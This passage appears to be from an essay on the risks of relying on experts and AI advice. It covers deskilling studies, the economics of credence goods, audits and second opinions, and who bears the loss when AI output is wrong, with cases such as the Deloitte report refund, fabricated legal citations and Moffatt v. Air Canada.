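A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before their clinics introduced it and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. That is a fall of six percentage points, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5.

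The doctors' patients may also have changed between the two periods. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over, so a somewhat younger group would have lowered the rate by itself. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between the patients, and they had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software.

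Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
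| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first period and the last in either group. This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The software also had no measurable benefit for these doctors while they used it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

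The inexperienced doctors had already done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. They found more growths with the software, but most of this improvement disappeared in the adjusted results when they stopped using it. They kept their skill but learned little from the software. The trial had no group of inexperienced doctors who worked without AI throughout, so it can't show whether those who used it would have improved more on their own.

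### Companies that can no longer judge their advisers

Organisations faced a similar problem long before AI. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal asked why companies pay for research when they could use what others discover. They argued that a company needs related knowledge of its own to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and use it commercially, an ability they called absorptive capacity. A company that does its own research makes discoveries and also becomes better at using other people's.

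They also thought the ability is hard to recover. A company that stops investing in a field may later fail to notice an important development there, because it no longer employs anyone who would see why it matters. It therefore sees no reason to start investing again.

If the director's company dismissed its tax specialist and bought every opinion from the outside firm, it would save his salary and might get better opinions. But nobody at the company would know whether the firm had started making aggressive claims to increase its percentage. Replacing him with an AI subscription would have the same effect. Keeping one person who could read an opinion critically might be enough to avoid this, provided he did enough tax work to stay good at it.

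Governments that rely heavily on management consultants run the same risk, though it is difficult to measure. Ian Kirkpatrick, Andrew Sturdy and colleagues found in 2019 that English hospital trusts which spent more on consultants tended to be less efficient. Consultants may have given poor advice, or managers may have become worse at using advice. But badly run hospitals may also need more help from consultants, and data on spending and efficiency can't directly show whether managers have lost skills.

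### Where the next specialists come from

When a company sends its tax work to an outside firm, the skill moves to that firm rather than disappearing. The firm's juniors prepare the simple claims, its partners correct them, and some juniors become partners. The company's director can go her whole career without learning tax law because other people keep learning it. If the firm gives the simple claims to an AI system, its partners will still be experts, but its juniors will lose the work that the partners learned from.

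A shortage would take a long time to notice. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members, evenly spread over careers of 30 years, so that about 33 retire and 33 join each year. If it halves its intake, it will still have about 830 members after ten years, and their average experience will have risen. Clients might see nothing wrong. But the profession will have about 170 fewer people with up to ten years' experience, and it can't replace them quickly because that experience still takes years to acquire.

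AI may not give firms a reason to hire fewer beginners. Shen and Tamkin cite studies of call centres, consulting and legal work in which less experienced workers gained most from AI assistance, which makes them better value to employ. But hiring figures alone wouldn't show whether a profession was training new experts. A firm could hire as many juniors as ever and still end up with fewer experts if the juniors passed every question to an AI system and learned as little as the programmers who had it write all their code.

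The tax profession still seems to need successors, because somebody has to notice when a new court decision makes the usual answer wrong. In Hila's terms, commuters can rely on the bridge only while there are still engineers. A defender of AI might reply that an AI system doesn't retire or get out of practice, and that if it gives better tax advice than the partners, clients lose nothing when the partners go. That is a fair argument for skills like long division, which most people can leave to a calculator because its answers are easy to check and almost never wrong.

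Human experts also differ from most AI systems in how they respond to someone who keeps asking for help. Liu and colleagues describe a mentor whose student returns with one coding problem after another. Eventually the mentor realises that the student isn't learning and stops solving the problems for him. AI assistants rarely refuse, but many human experts don't behave like mentors either. The outside tax firm earns its fee each time the director needs an opinion, so it has no financial reason to make her less dependent on it.

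Developers can also build AI systems that teach. Liu and colleagues mention an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and others in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse afterwards without it. A version designed as a tutor partly prevented this. A firm could similarly ask its juniors to write their own answer before seeing the AI system's, then explain any difference to a partner.

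This would make the juniors slower, and the firm would bear the cost. A rival that gave its simple claims to an AI system could charge clients less and, in a few years, offer the first firm's trained juniors a higher salary. So each firm would be tempted to leave the training to the others.

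## How human organisations keep unchecked experts reliable

A tax firm that saves money by not training its juniors could save more by reading only half of the engineers' notes and guessing the rest when it writes an opinion for the finance director. She would be unlikely to notice, because the opinion would look much the same. Companies still buy tax opinions every day, assuming that something keeps the firms careful.

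In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to the position of experts' clients. Philosophers usually start with simpler cases, such as a stranger giving directions, who has no reason to lie. Experts know more than the stranger, but they may also gain by misleading their clients, who are less able to tell when the advice is implausible. Guerrero therefore asks which institutions could make it appropriate to trust experts.

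### Knowing who knows what

An organisation first has to know which of its members to ask. In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Wegner noticed that couples divide up what they remember. One partner may remember birthdays and the other when the car needs servicing, and each knows what to ask the other. Wegner's term for this, transactive memory, covers both what the members of a group know between them and their shared sense of who knows what.

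Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*, taught people to assemble transistor radios, training some in groups and others alone. A week later, everyone worked in threes to recall the procedure and build a radio. People trained in groups stayed in them, and people trained alone were put into new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

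Videotapes suggested that the groups that trained together did better mainly because of transactive memory, rather than because their members liked each other more. Members specialised in different parts of the job and accepted each other's word about them. In a follow-up, Moreland and other colleagues trained people in groups and then moved them to new ones, where they did no better than people who had trained alone. Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that later studies, in laboratories and workplaces, have consistently linked transactive memory with better performance.

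The radio builders had good reason to trust each other's word, because they had watched each other work. In a large company, people may know only a colleague's job title and what he says about himself. Pearsall, Ellis and Bell (2008), in *Slippage in the System*, had 69 teams of four students defend a region in a computer simulation in which each member had different vehicles and knowledge. Teams did worse when their members misdescribed their own expertise more often, and these errors accounted for about 14% of the variation in performance. The misdescriptions may not have caused all of the poor performance, since weak teams may make more mistakes of every kind. However, sending information to the wrong teammate had almost no relation to performance, which suggests that the teams weren't just careless in general.

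A group can also agree on who its expert is and be wrong. *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* therefore treats the accuracy of such beliefs separately from how widely the group shares them. Even if the director knows whom to ask about the research credit, she still has to worry about whether he took the trouble to get the answer right.

### What the buyer can't see

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality, or whether he needed it, even after receiving it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, explain what can go wrong with the example of a car that has broken down. It may need only oil or it may need a new engine, and the owner can't tell which. A new engine would fix either problem, but oil would fix only the minor one. The garage can cheat him in three ways:

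| | What happens | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | The car needs an engine and gets oil | Liability: the garage must pay if the car still doesn't work |
| Overcharging | The car gets oil and the owner pays for an engine | Verifiability: the owner can see which work the garage did |
| Overtreatment | The car needs oil and gets an engine | Prices that make both jobs equally profitable |

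The owner will notice undertreatment, because his car won't start. After overtreatment or overcharging, he drives away satisfied. If the garage is liable but he can't see what it did, it will prefer overcharging to overtreatment, because it can charge for a new engine without buying one. He can prevent overcharging by asking for the old parts, but the garage may then replace a good engine.

Prices can remove that temptation. Suppose the oil costs the garage $100, including labour, and the engine costs it $2,000. If it charges $200 and $2,600, it makes $100 on the oil and $600 on the engine, so it will recommend an engine every time. If it charges $300 and $2,200, it makes $200 either way and has no reason to recommend the wrong job. A car owner who knows the garage's costs can work this out from the prices, so charging the same margin on both jobs will attract customers.

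Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that a market can solve these problems at no extra cost if customers are alike, each customer stays with the expert who made the diagnosis, and there is either liability or verifiability. With verifiability alone, experts charge the same markup on every treatment. With liability alone, they can charge one price whatever the fault is, and then they gain nothing by exaggerating it.

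These conditions are demanding, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit that assuming customers know an expert's costs is very strong. In a laboratory market with 936 participants, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter found that liability made a large difference, as the theory predicts, but verifiability made only a small one (*The Economics of Credence Goods*). It therefore seems unwise to rely on prices alone to keep experts honest.

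If the outside tax firm charges 20% of the credit, it earns $60,000 from a $300,000 credit and nothing if it advises that the redesign doesn't qualify. A fixed fee, owed whatever the firm concludes, would avoid this conflict of interest. For the same reason, some countries stop doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe. In an experiment with test patients in Chinese hospitals, doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients than for uninsured ones, but only when the doctors would receive a share of the sale.

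### A patient who needed no fillings

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) describe that experiment, among others, in *Health Services as Credence Goods* before reporting their own. They sent one test patient to 180 randomly chosen Swiss dentists. He had slight decay in the enamel of one tooth, which should not be filled according to Swiss guidelines and four dentists who advised the researchers. Every dentist could examine him and see the same X-ray.

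Fifty of the 180, or 28%, recommended treatment that he didn't need. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs, about $550. They proposed between one and six fillings, and together they named 13 different teeth.

Dentists with free time were more likely to recommend fillings. For each extra day that the patient would have to wait for the next appointment, the chance of such a recommendation was more than one percentage point lower. This fits the idea that dentists invent work when they have too little of it, but the experiment can't rule out that bad dentists have more free appointments because patients avoid them. Greed would also not explain why the dentists disagreed so much about which teeth to fill, so some of them were probably careless or honestly mistaken.

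Nearly three-quarters of the dentists gave the right advice to a patient who wouldn't have known if it was wrong. But the experiment could detect only unnecessary treatment. The researchers couldn't ethically send a patient with a serious problem and let dentists miss it, so the 28% figure doesn't measure how often they would have missed one.

### When an occasional check is enough

Experts may do good work when nobody is looking because they are conscientious, or because somebody might check later. Suppose an adviser saves g by skipping care, but with probability q someone catches her and she loses L. Her expected loss from skipping care is qL, so even a selfish adviser should take care if qL is at least g.

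Suppose reading the engineers' notes properly costs the firm $2,000 in time, and the firm would lose $50,000 in damages and future business if someone found out it hadn't read them properly. Then q has to be at least 2,000 ÷ 50,000, or 4%. If somebody thoroughly checks four in every 100 opinions, and the firm can't predict which four, it pays the firm to be careful with all 100, so clients can also rely on the 96 that nobody checks.

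This calculation helps with a disagreement about why laypeople believe experts. Jean Goodwin, who studies argumentation, describes people commonly reasoning that they can trust an expert because she would not risk her reputation by saying something false. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, objects that people also commonly think in stereotypes, so the popularity of this reasoning doesn't make it good. He is right, but the reasoning is good when q and L are large enough. Because it is bad when the expert has little to lose or will never be found out, a client should try to learn which case applies.

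The 4% depends on favourable assumptions. If a check exposes only half of the careless work, somebody has to check 8% of the opinions. If the firm is nearly bankrupt, with only $10,000 left to lose, the figure rises from 4% to 20%. Similarly, Rasch and Waibel found that car repairers had a stronger incentive to overcharge if they cared little about their reputation or were in financial trouble. Careful advisers sometimes get into trouble too. If a careful opinion has a 1% chance of costing the firm $50,000, a careless one must have a 5% chance, because the incentive to be careful comes only from the difference between the two risks.

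The model also leaves out honest incompetence. An adviser who can't tell research from routine maintenance will give the same bad advice however much she stands to lose. And if nobody ever notices a certain kind of error, q is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter it. More checking doesn't always help either. Rolin reports Karen Frost-Arnold's warning that some scientists take close monitoring as a sign of disrespect and stop trying to live up to their monitors' expectations.

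### Licences, lawsuits and reputations

Licensing keeps out some incompetent people by requiring them to show some ability before they can practise. It also gives those who qualify a licence they can lose. Mark Anderson and colleagues estimated that the midwife licensing requirements some American states introduced in the early twentieth century reduced deaths among mothers by around 7%.

A licence shows what someone could do when she was examined, but not how hard she will try ten years later. Gottschalk and colleagues describe an Indian study in which test patients visited public and private health care providers. The private providers lacked medical qualifications, but their diagnoses and treatments were about as good as the public providers' because they made more effort. Both groups had plenty of room to improve, since 70% of the providers gave an unnecessary treatment.

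Liability makes carelessness more expensive if clients find out and act, but few do. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which looked at New York hospitals in 1984, Russell Localio and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of injuries due to negligence led to a malpractice claim. If the chance of a penalty (q) is 2% and a doctor saves $2,000 by skipping care, the penalty (L) has to be at least $100,000 to offset the saving. Many doctors also have insurance that pays the damages, so they have less to lose. Lawsuits alone therefore look like a weak safeguard, though a hospital may still discipline a doctor whom no patient sues.

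Reputation can work without a court, but it depends on what customers notice. A garage that replaces engines unnecessarily may have excellent reviews, because all its customers drive away in working cars. In the laboratory market, letting sellers build a reputation had little effect. Customers who know more seem to fare better. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have had one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors may be healthier than average, or more afraid of surgery, but the gap is also consistent with surgeons being more careful about recommending operations to patients who can judge the advice.

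### Reviewers, auditors and second opinions

When customers can't judge the work, another expert may be able to. Scientific journals send articles to other researchers before publishing them. These reviewers don't audit the underlying research, and they miss a lot of what is on the page. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* reported that they had put eight weaknesses into an article and sent it to reviewers, who noticed two on average. A reviewer usually works without pay and loses almost nothing by missing a mistake, so her own L in the calculation is close to zero.

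Auditors can inspect records that reviewers never see, but the company they inspect often chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested whether this matters in Gujarat, an Indian state where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

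The researchers changed several things at once, so their result doesn't show how much each change contributed. But it is good evidence that professionals with the same training can be reliable or unreliable depending on the rules they work under. Knowing that an auditor had checked the factory was therefore of very little use without knowing which rules the auditor worked under.

A client can also check an expert's advice by getting a second opinion. If 28% of dentists would recommend unnecessary fillings and their mistakes are independent, two randomly chosen dentists will both do so only about 8% of the time. That figure will be higher if both learned the same bad habit or both earn money from fillings. Even when both recommend unnecessary fillings, they may name different teeth, which would alert the patient to a problem. If the dentists disagree, the patient has to decide whom to believe.

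The mere prospect of a second opinion seems to have less effect. Gottschalk and colleagues had their patient tell some of the dentists that he had sent his X-ray to an internet service and was curious to compare the answers. This didn't significantly change how often dentists recommended unnecessary treatment. The dentists may not have worried about being contradicted because they expected a patient to attribute conflicting answers to a difference of professional opinion.

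### When everyone relies on someone else's check

In February 2003, surgeons at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina transplanted a heart and lungs from a donor with type A blood into Jésica Santillán, a 17-year-old with type O. Her body rejected the organs, and she died two weeks later despite a second transplant.

Comparing two blood types would have revealed the mistake. The surgeon later explained that he had assumed the organs matched because the agency that distributes them had offered them for his patient. The agency's staff had apparently assumed that a surgeon who asked for organs for a particular patient would know which ones she could take. She wasn't on the computer's list of matching patients, but each side had a reason to think the other had checked. The hospital afterwards required several members of the transplant team to confirm the match.

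Extra checks help only if people don't relax because of them. Suppose one careful checker misses 5% of mismatches. Two working independently would both miss only 0.25%. But if each relies on the other and checks so casually that he misses 30%, together they will miss 9%, and the hospital would have been safer with one careful person. Each also has less reason to take care, since the other may catch his mistake before it does harm, and they can share the blame if neither does.

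The director could create the same problem if she assumes that the outside firm will correct her specialist's mistakes, while the firm assumes that he has already checked the facts about the factory. To avoid this, she could ask the specialist and the firm to each write down what they have checked themselves.

### Experts who are careful and still wrong

Safeguards against carelessness don't help if even careful experts don't know the answer. In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when people should trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, and Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgements were often very good. They agreed on two conditions. The situation must contain regularities that make outcomes predictable, and the expert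 must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

Chess meets both conditions, because the same patterns recur and players soon find out about their mistakes. Choosing individual shares probably doesn't meet the first, since prices already reflect most of the signs investors might learn to read. Kahneman and Klein warned that people can feel just as confident when the conditions don't hold, so experts' confidence is a poor guide to their reliability. They also thought a professional can be skilled at some parts of a job but not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging routine accounts and much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

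The director's tax specialist only partly meets the conditions. He can study the law, and he soon finds out if he files a form incorrectly. But the tax authority never examines most of the claims he approves, so he gets little feedback on whether they would survive a challenge. Twenty years of experience may have increased his confidence in those judgements much more than their accuracy.

Political forecasting offers even worse conditions for learning. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts over roughly two decades. On average, the experts did only slightly better than someone who treated every outcome as equally likely, and simple rules that projected recent trends did better than most of them. They predicted events in their own specialty no better than well-informed people from other fields. But they beat undergraduates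 who had read only a short summary of the facts, so their knowledge had some value. In later tournaments with shorter-term questions and regular scores, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers found forecasters who did much better, which fits what Kahneman and Klein say about feedback.

Mizrahi uses such research to argue far more generally that when nobody yet knows the answer, an expert's judgement doesn't make a claim significantly more likely to be true, because experts often do no better than novices or chance. He adds that experts have much the same biases as everyone else. For example, judges are influenced by irrelevant numbers, and doctors give different answers depending on whether a treatment is described in terms of gains or losses.

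Mizrahi's evidence should make people cautious about experts who predict elections, but it doesn't support so broad a conclusion about experts. An irrelevant number may bias a judge as much as a layperson, but the judge will still know far more law. A dentist who is wrong about 28% of harmless spots may still be much better than her patient at reading an X-ray. To show that an expert is no use, Mizrahi would have to compare her accuracy with a layperson's on the questions people ask her.

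### Different answers to the same case

Clients rarely take the same case to several experts, so they seldom learn how much depends on which one they get. Researchers can make that comparison for them. In 2015, Joann Elmore and colleagues gave slides of breast tissue to 115 American pathologists and compared their diagnoses with those that three specialists had agreed on. The pathologists' diagnoses matched the specialists' 75% of the time overall and 96% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 48% of the time for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but aren't cancer.

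The three specialists may have been wrong about some slides, so these figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. But when two pathologists give different diagnoses for the same slide, at least one is wrong. A woman with atypia could therefore receive different treatment depending on who looked at her slide.

Expert judgements vary similarly outside medicine. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company where underwriters independently set prices for the same customers. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%, equivalent to prices of $9,500 and $16,700. The company had not noticed this for years because normally only one underwriter saw each customer. The book also cites a 1981 study in which 208 American judges chose sentences for the same 16 imaginary criminals. The average sentence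 was seven years, but two randomly chosen judges would differ by almost four years on average.

Scatter of this kind is easier to reduce than an error that everyone shares. If a company averages the prices of four underwriters who work independently, the random part of the error will be about half as large as a single underwriter's. The company will still lose money if all four underestimate the same risk.

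### The standard that AI has to meet

Human experts' accuracy varies too much to provide a single standard for AI. A system that agreed with the three specialists 80% of the time would be much worse than an ordinary pathologist at recognising invasive cancer, but much better at recognising atypia. Matching the experts is also not always good enough, because a system that did as well as the Swiss dentists would recommend unnecessary treatment to more than a quarter of patients like theirs.

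AI should be compared with experts working under their usual safeguards, because people rely on the safeguards as well as the experts. An ideal adviser who reads every page and has no stake in the result is an unfair standard, since few clients can hire one, while one professional working alone can be too easy a standard. If a hospital has two pathologists read every difficult slide, an AI system should be compared with the two of them together. Where the usual safeguard is an auditor whom the factory chose and paid, the human standard may be so low that beating it proves very little.

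For the director, the relevant comparison is with the opinion she can get from her specialist, reviewed by the outside firm, at a price the company can afford and before the return is due. She is unlikely to find out how often such opinions are right, because the tax authority never examines most of the claims.

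## Who answers when AI advice is wrong

Unlike a careless tax specialist, a language model has no job, licence or reputation to lose. If a company acts on bad advice from an AI system, the loss has to fall on a person or an organisation, such as the company itself, a professional who passed the answer on, a business that offered the system to its customers, or the developer. Who bears the loss matters because a penalty leads to better answers only if it falls on someone who can check or improve them.

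### The report that Deloitte partly refunded

Letters that Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released under freedom of information law show how false citations got past several people. In December 2024 the department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a computer system that automates penalties for welfare claimants and give independent advice on whether it was operating as intended. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report, dated July 2025, cited two books and an article that apparently don't exist.

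In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte said its team had used an AI system, with the client's consent, to help analyse the computer code. Just before issuing the report, the team also used ChatGPT and an in-house AI platform to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete the citations in the right style. The output contained errors even though the team had supplied the full list of sources. Everyone on the team had been trained to check AI output against the sources, and they reviewed the output but missed some of the errors.

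Anyone at the department could also have looked up the books. Instead, Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher of health and welfare law, raised the alarm, Newsday (2025) reported. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) says the Finance Department learned of the errors from the press. The supposed author of the two books confirmed that neither existed. A journalist also pointed to a real article that Deloitte had cited under the wrong title, and suggested that it didn't support Deloitte's point.

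On 8 September 2025 the department demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11. It argued that this payment was for a report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Deloitte refunded the instalment, about 22% of the contract, and the public bore the rest of the cost. The released letters contain no claim against OpenAI, whose models produced the false citations.

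Deloitte corrected the citations and the case summary, and said that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. That may be true, since people often reach a conclusion first and add the footnotes later. But the department had hired Deloitte for an expert judgement on the system, and it got money back because of mistakes that anyone could find with a library catalogue. The department would have had much stronger grounds for complaint if the analysis of the code had been wrong, but it would have been much less likely to discover the error.

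Still, the department had a contract, a payment it could demand back and a named partner to write to, and Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a second review. The department would have had none of this if its own staff had asked a chatbot directly.

### Lawyers who signed without reading

Courts have dealt with invented citations far more often than consulting clients have. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about "hallucinations", material that an AI system has made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that somebody relied on such material, so the database leaves out hallucinations that courts did not notice.

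The numbers fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models. Lawyers don't seem to be using AI less. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Nadia Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If Charlotin is right, answers became more reliable even though the courts were fining lawyers rather than the developers who train the models. That would support the view that reliability doesn't depend on accountability. But lawyers may also have started checking more carefully, and courts may be missing some of the subtler errors.

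In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side objected, the lawyers submitted texts for the decisions, also invented by ChatGPT. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

On 13 November 2026, a Delaware court ruled on a more complicated chain of delegation in *Leiske v. Kidd*. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) describes how a senior partner drafted part of a brief with an AI tool that his firm had not approved for general use. He left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then signed the brief without checking them himself. Five days later, the opposing lawyers reported false quotations. The partner blamed the paralegal's oversight and filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks around the invented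 passages but kept the wrong descriptions of the cases.

The court accepted that lawyers routinely ask juniors to check citations, but held that whoever signs a filing remains responsible for its citations. It ordered the partner to pay $2,500 himself. The firm paid nothing because it had banned unapproved tools, required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and trained more than 200 employees.

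A fine of that size is a weak deterrent by itself. A lawyer who charges $600 an hour and saves five hours by not reading the cases gains $3,000, so by the qL calculation he would profit even if he were certain to be caught. The damage to his reputation probably matters more, and courts can stop lawyers from practising. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers for six months. Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations* reports that they had admitted not vetting the citations in briefs written by unlicensed writers.

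In an Illinois case, the lawyers relied on each other much as the surgeon and the organ agency did at Duke. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a partner who drafted with ChatGPT and knew that other partners would review her work. They did, but the lead lawyer didn't think his final review included checking the cases. The opposing side identified 14 places where a case didn't support the brief's claims. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000.

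Sometimes the client is penalised too. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, a defence lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited didn't exist. After he filed more false citations, the judge entered judgment against his client without deciding the trademark dispute. The client had even less chance than the lawyer of spotting an invented case. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) adds that in October the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

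A client can sue a negligent lawyer and win but still collect nothing. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports on a Cleveland lawyer who owed more than $647,000 in judgments, most of it for mishandling a couple's dispute with a roofing company, which had nothing to do with AI. By March 2026 she had paid none of the court-ordered penalties, including $7,500 for citing four invented cases. So clients can take more reassurance from a professional's accountability than they should.

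According to Hicks, most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves. They had no lawyer who could catch the mistake, or whom they could sue for it afterwards. In a 2023 Maine case, the court dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and imposed legal fees and costs as a penalty.

### A chatbot on an airline's website

A business may have to answer for the errors of a chatbot it offers to the public. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its reply, customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which allowed no applications after the trip. Moffatt also phoned an employee to ask how large the discount was, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned this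 rule. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline had to take reasonable care over everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

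It made sense to penalise the airline, which had written the policy and could have tested the chatbot against it in minutes. But the case was unusually easy because the chatbot's answer could be checked against an official one. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. A business whose chatbot misjudged the research credit could argue that it had tested the system carefully and that even good specialists get such questions wrong. The customer would then have to prove that the business was careless, as well as that the answer was wrong.

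### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it can get the blame, even if they had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. But automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and this crew suddenly had to do so while some instruments gave false readings. She objects to accounts that concentrate on the pilots' errors and neglect how designers and managers had divided the work between the crew and the machine.

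Her idea doesn't fit the Delaware partner, who chose the AI tool, had the cases available and needed only to read them. It better fits the paralegal he blamed, who chose neither the tool nor the text. The court was right not to let the partner pass the blame down. Another Delaware judge also seems to have considered how much control each lawyer had. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the judge found three lawyers had broken the rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third said he had received the brief at the last minute, though he accepted responsibility.

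Elish's warning matters more when an employer decides how much checking people can do. Suppose a hospital gives a radiologist 200 AI-written scan reports to approve each day. At two minutes each, they take her six hours and 40 minutes, and she can't examine every scan properly in that time. If 1% of the reports contain a serious error, she has to find two among the 200. When she misses one, the patient can blame her because she signed the report, but only the hospital can give her fewer reports and only the developer can make them more accurate. Koskinen thinks trust requires a responsible agent, and the radiologist's signature doesn't provide one because she can't really vouch for what she signed.

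### What developers and insurers will pay for

Developers try to leave most of the risk with their users. In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI tells users not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. It also limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240, though some countries' laws override such limits. Banks can also leave clients with the risk from AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear an agent's losses.

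Suppose the tax authority rejects the director's $300,000 claim and adds a $60,000 penalty, the usual 20% for an inaccurate return. If she relied on the outside firm, she may be able to avoid the penalty by showing reasonable cause, and otherwise the company can try to recover the money from the firm. Both options should remain even if the firm got its answer from a chatbot, because the firm still gave the advice. If she used the chatbot herself, she would have to persuade a court that it was a competent adviser. The court's treatment of Dealers Auto, which blamed its tax software, suggests this would be hard, and if she failed, her remaining claim would be for $240.

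Users' conversations with a chatbot may also be used against them in court. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* describes a March 2026 Delaware ruling about Krafton, a South Korean video game publisher that had bought a studio for $500 million. The court found that Krafton's chief executive had followed ChatGPT's guidance in breaching the agreement, and his chat records became evidence. As a chief executive, he could afford lawyers and could easily have had someone check the plan.

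Insurance could help hold people accountable for mistakes they can't afford to pay for. An insurer would also have a reason to find out how often an AI system is wrong before setting a price. But some insurers are withdrawing cover for this risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applies to the policies professionals buy in case they give bad advice. A tax firm whose policy has this exclusion might have to pay for an AI-related mistake itself.

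Other insurers have begun to sell cover for AI errors. The *Financial Times* reported in May 2025 that Armilla, a start-up, had developed a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. A single wrong answer would not trigger a payout. The policy therefore protects a business whose chatbot gets worse, but not a customer who receives one of the 5% of answers expected to be wrong.

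### A defective product or bad advice?

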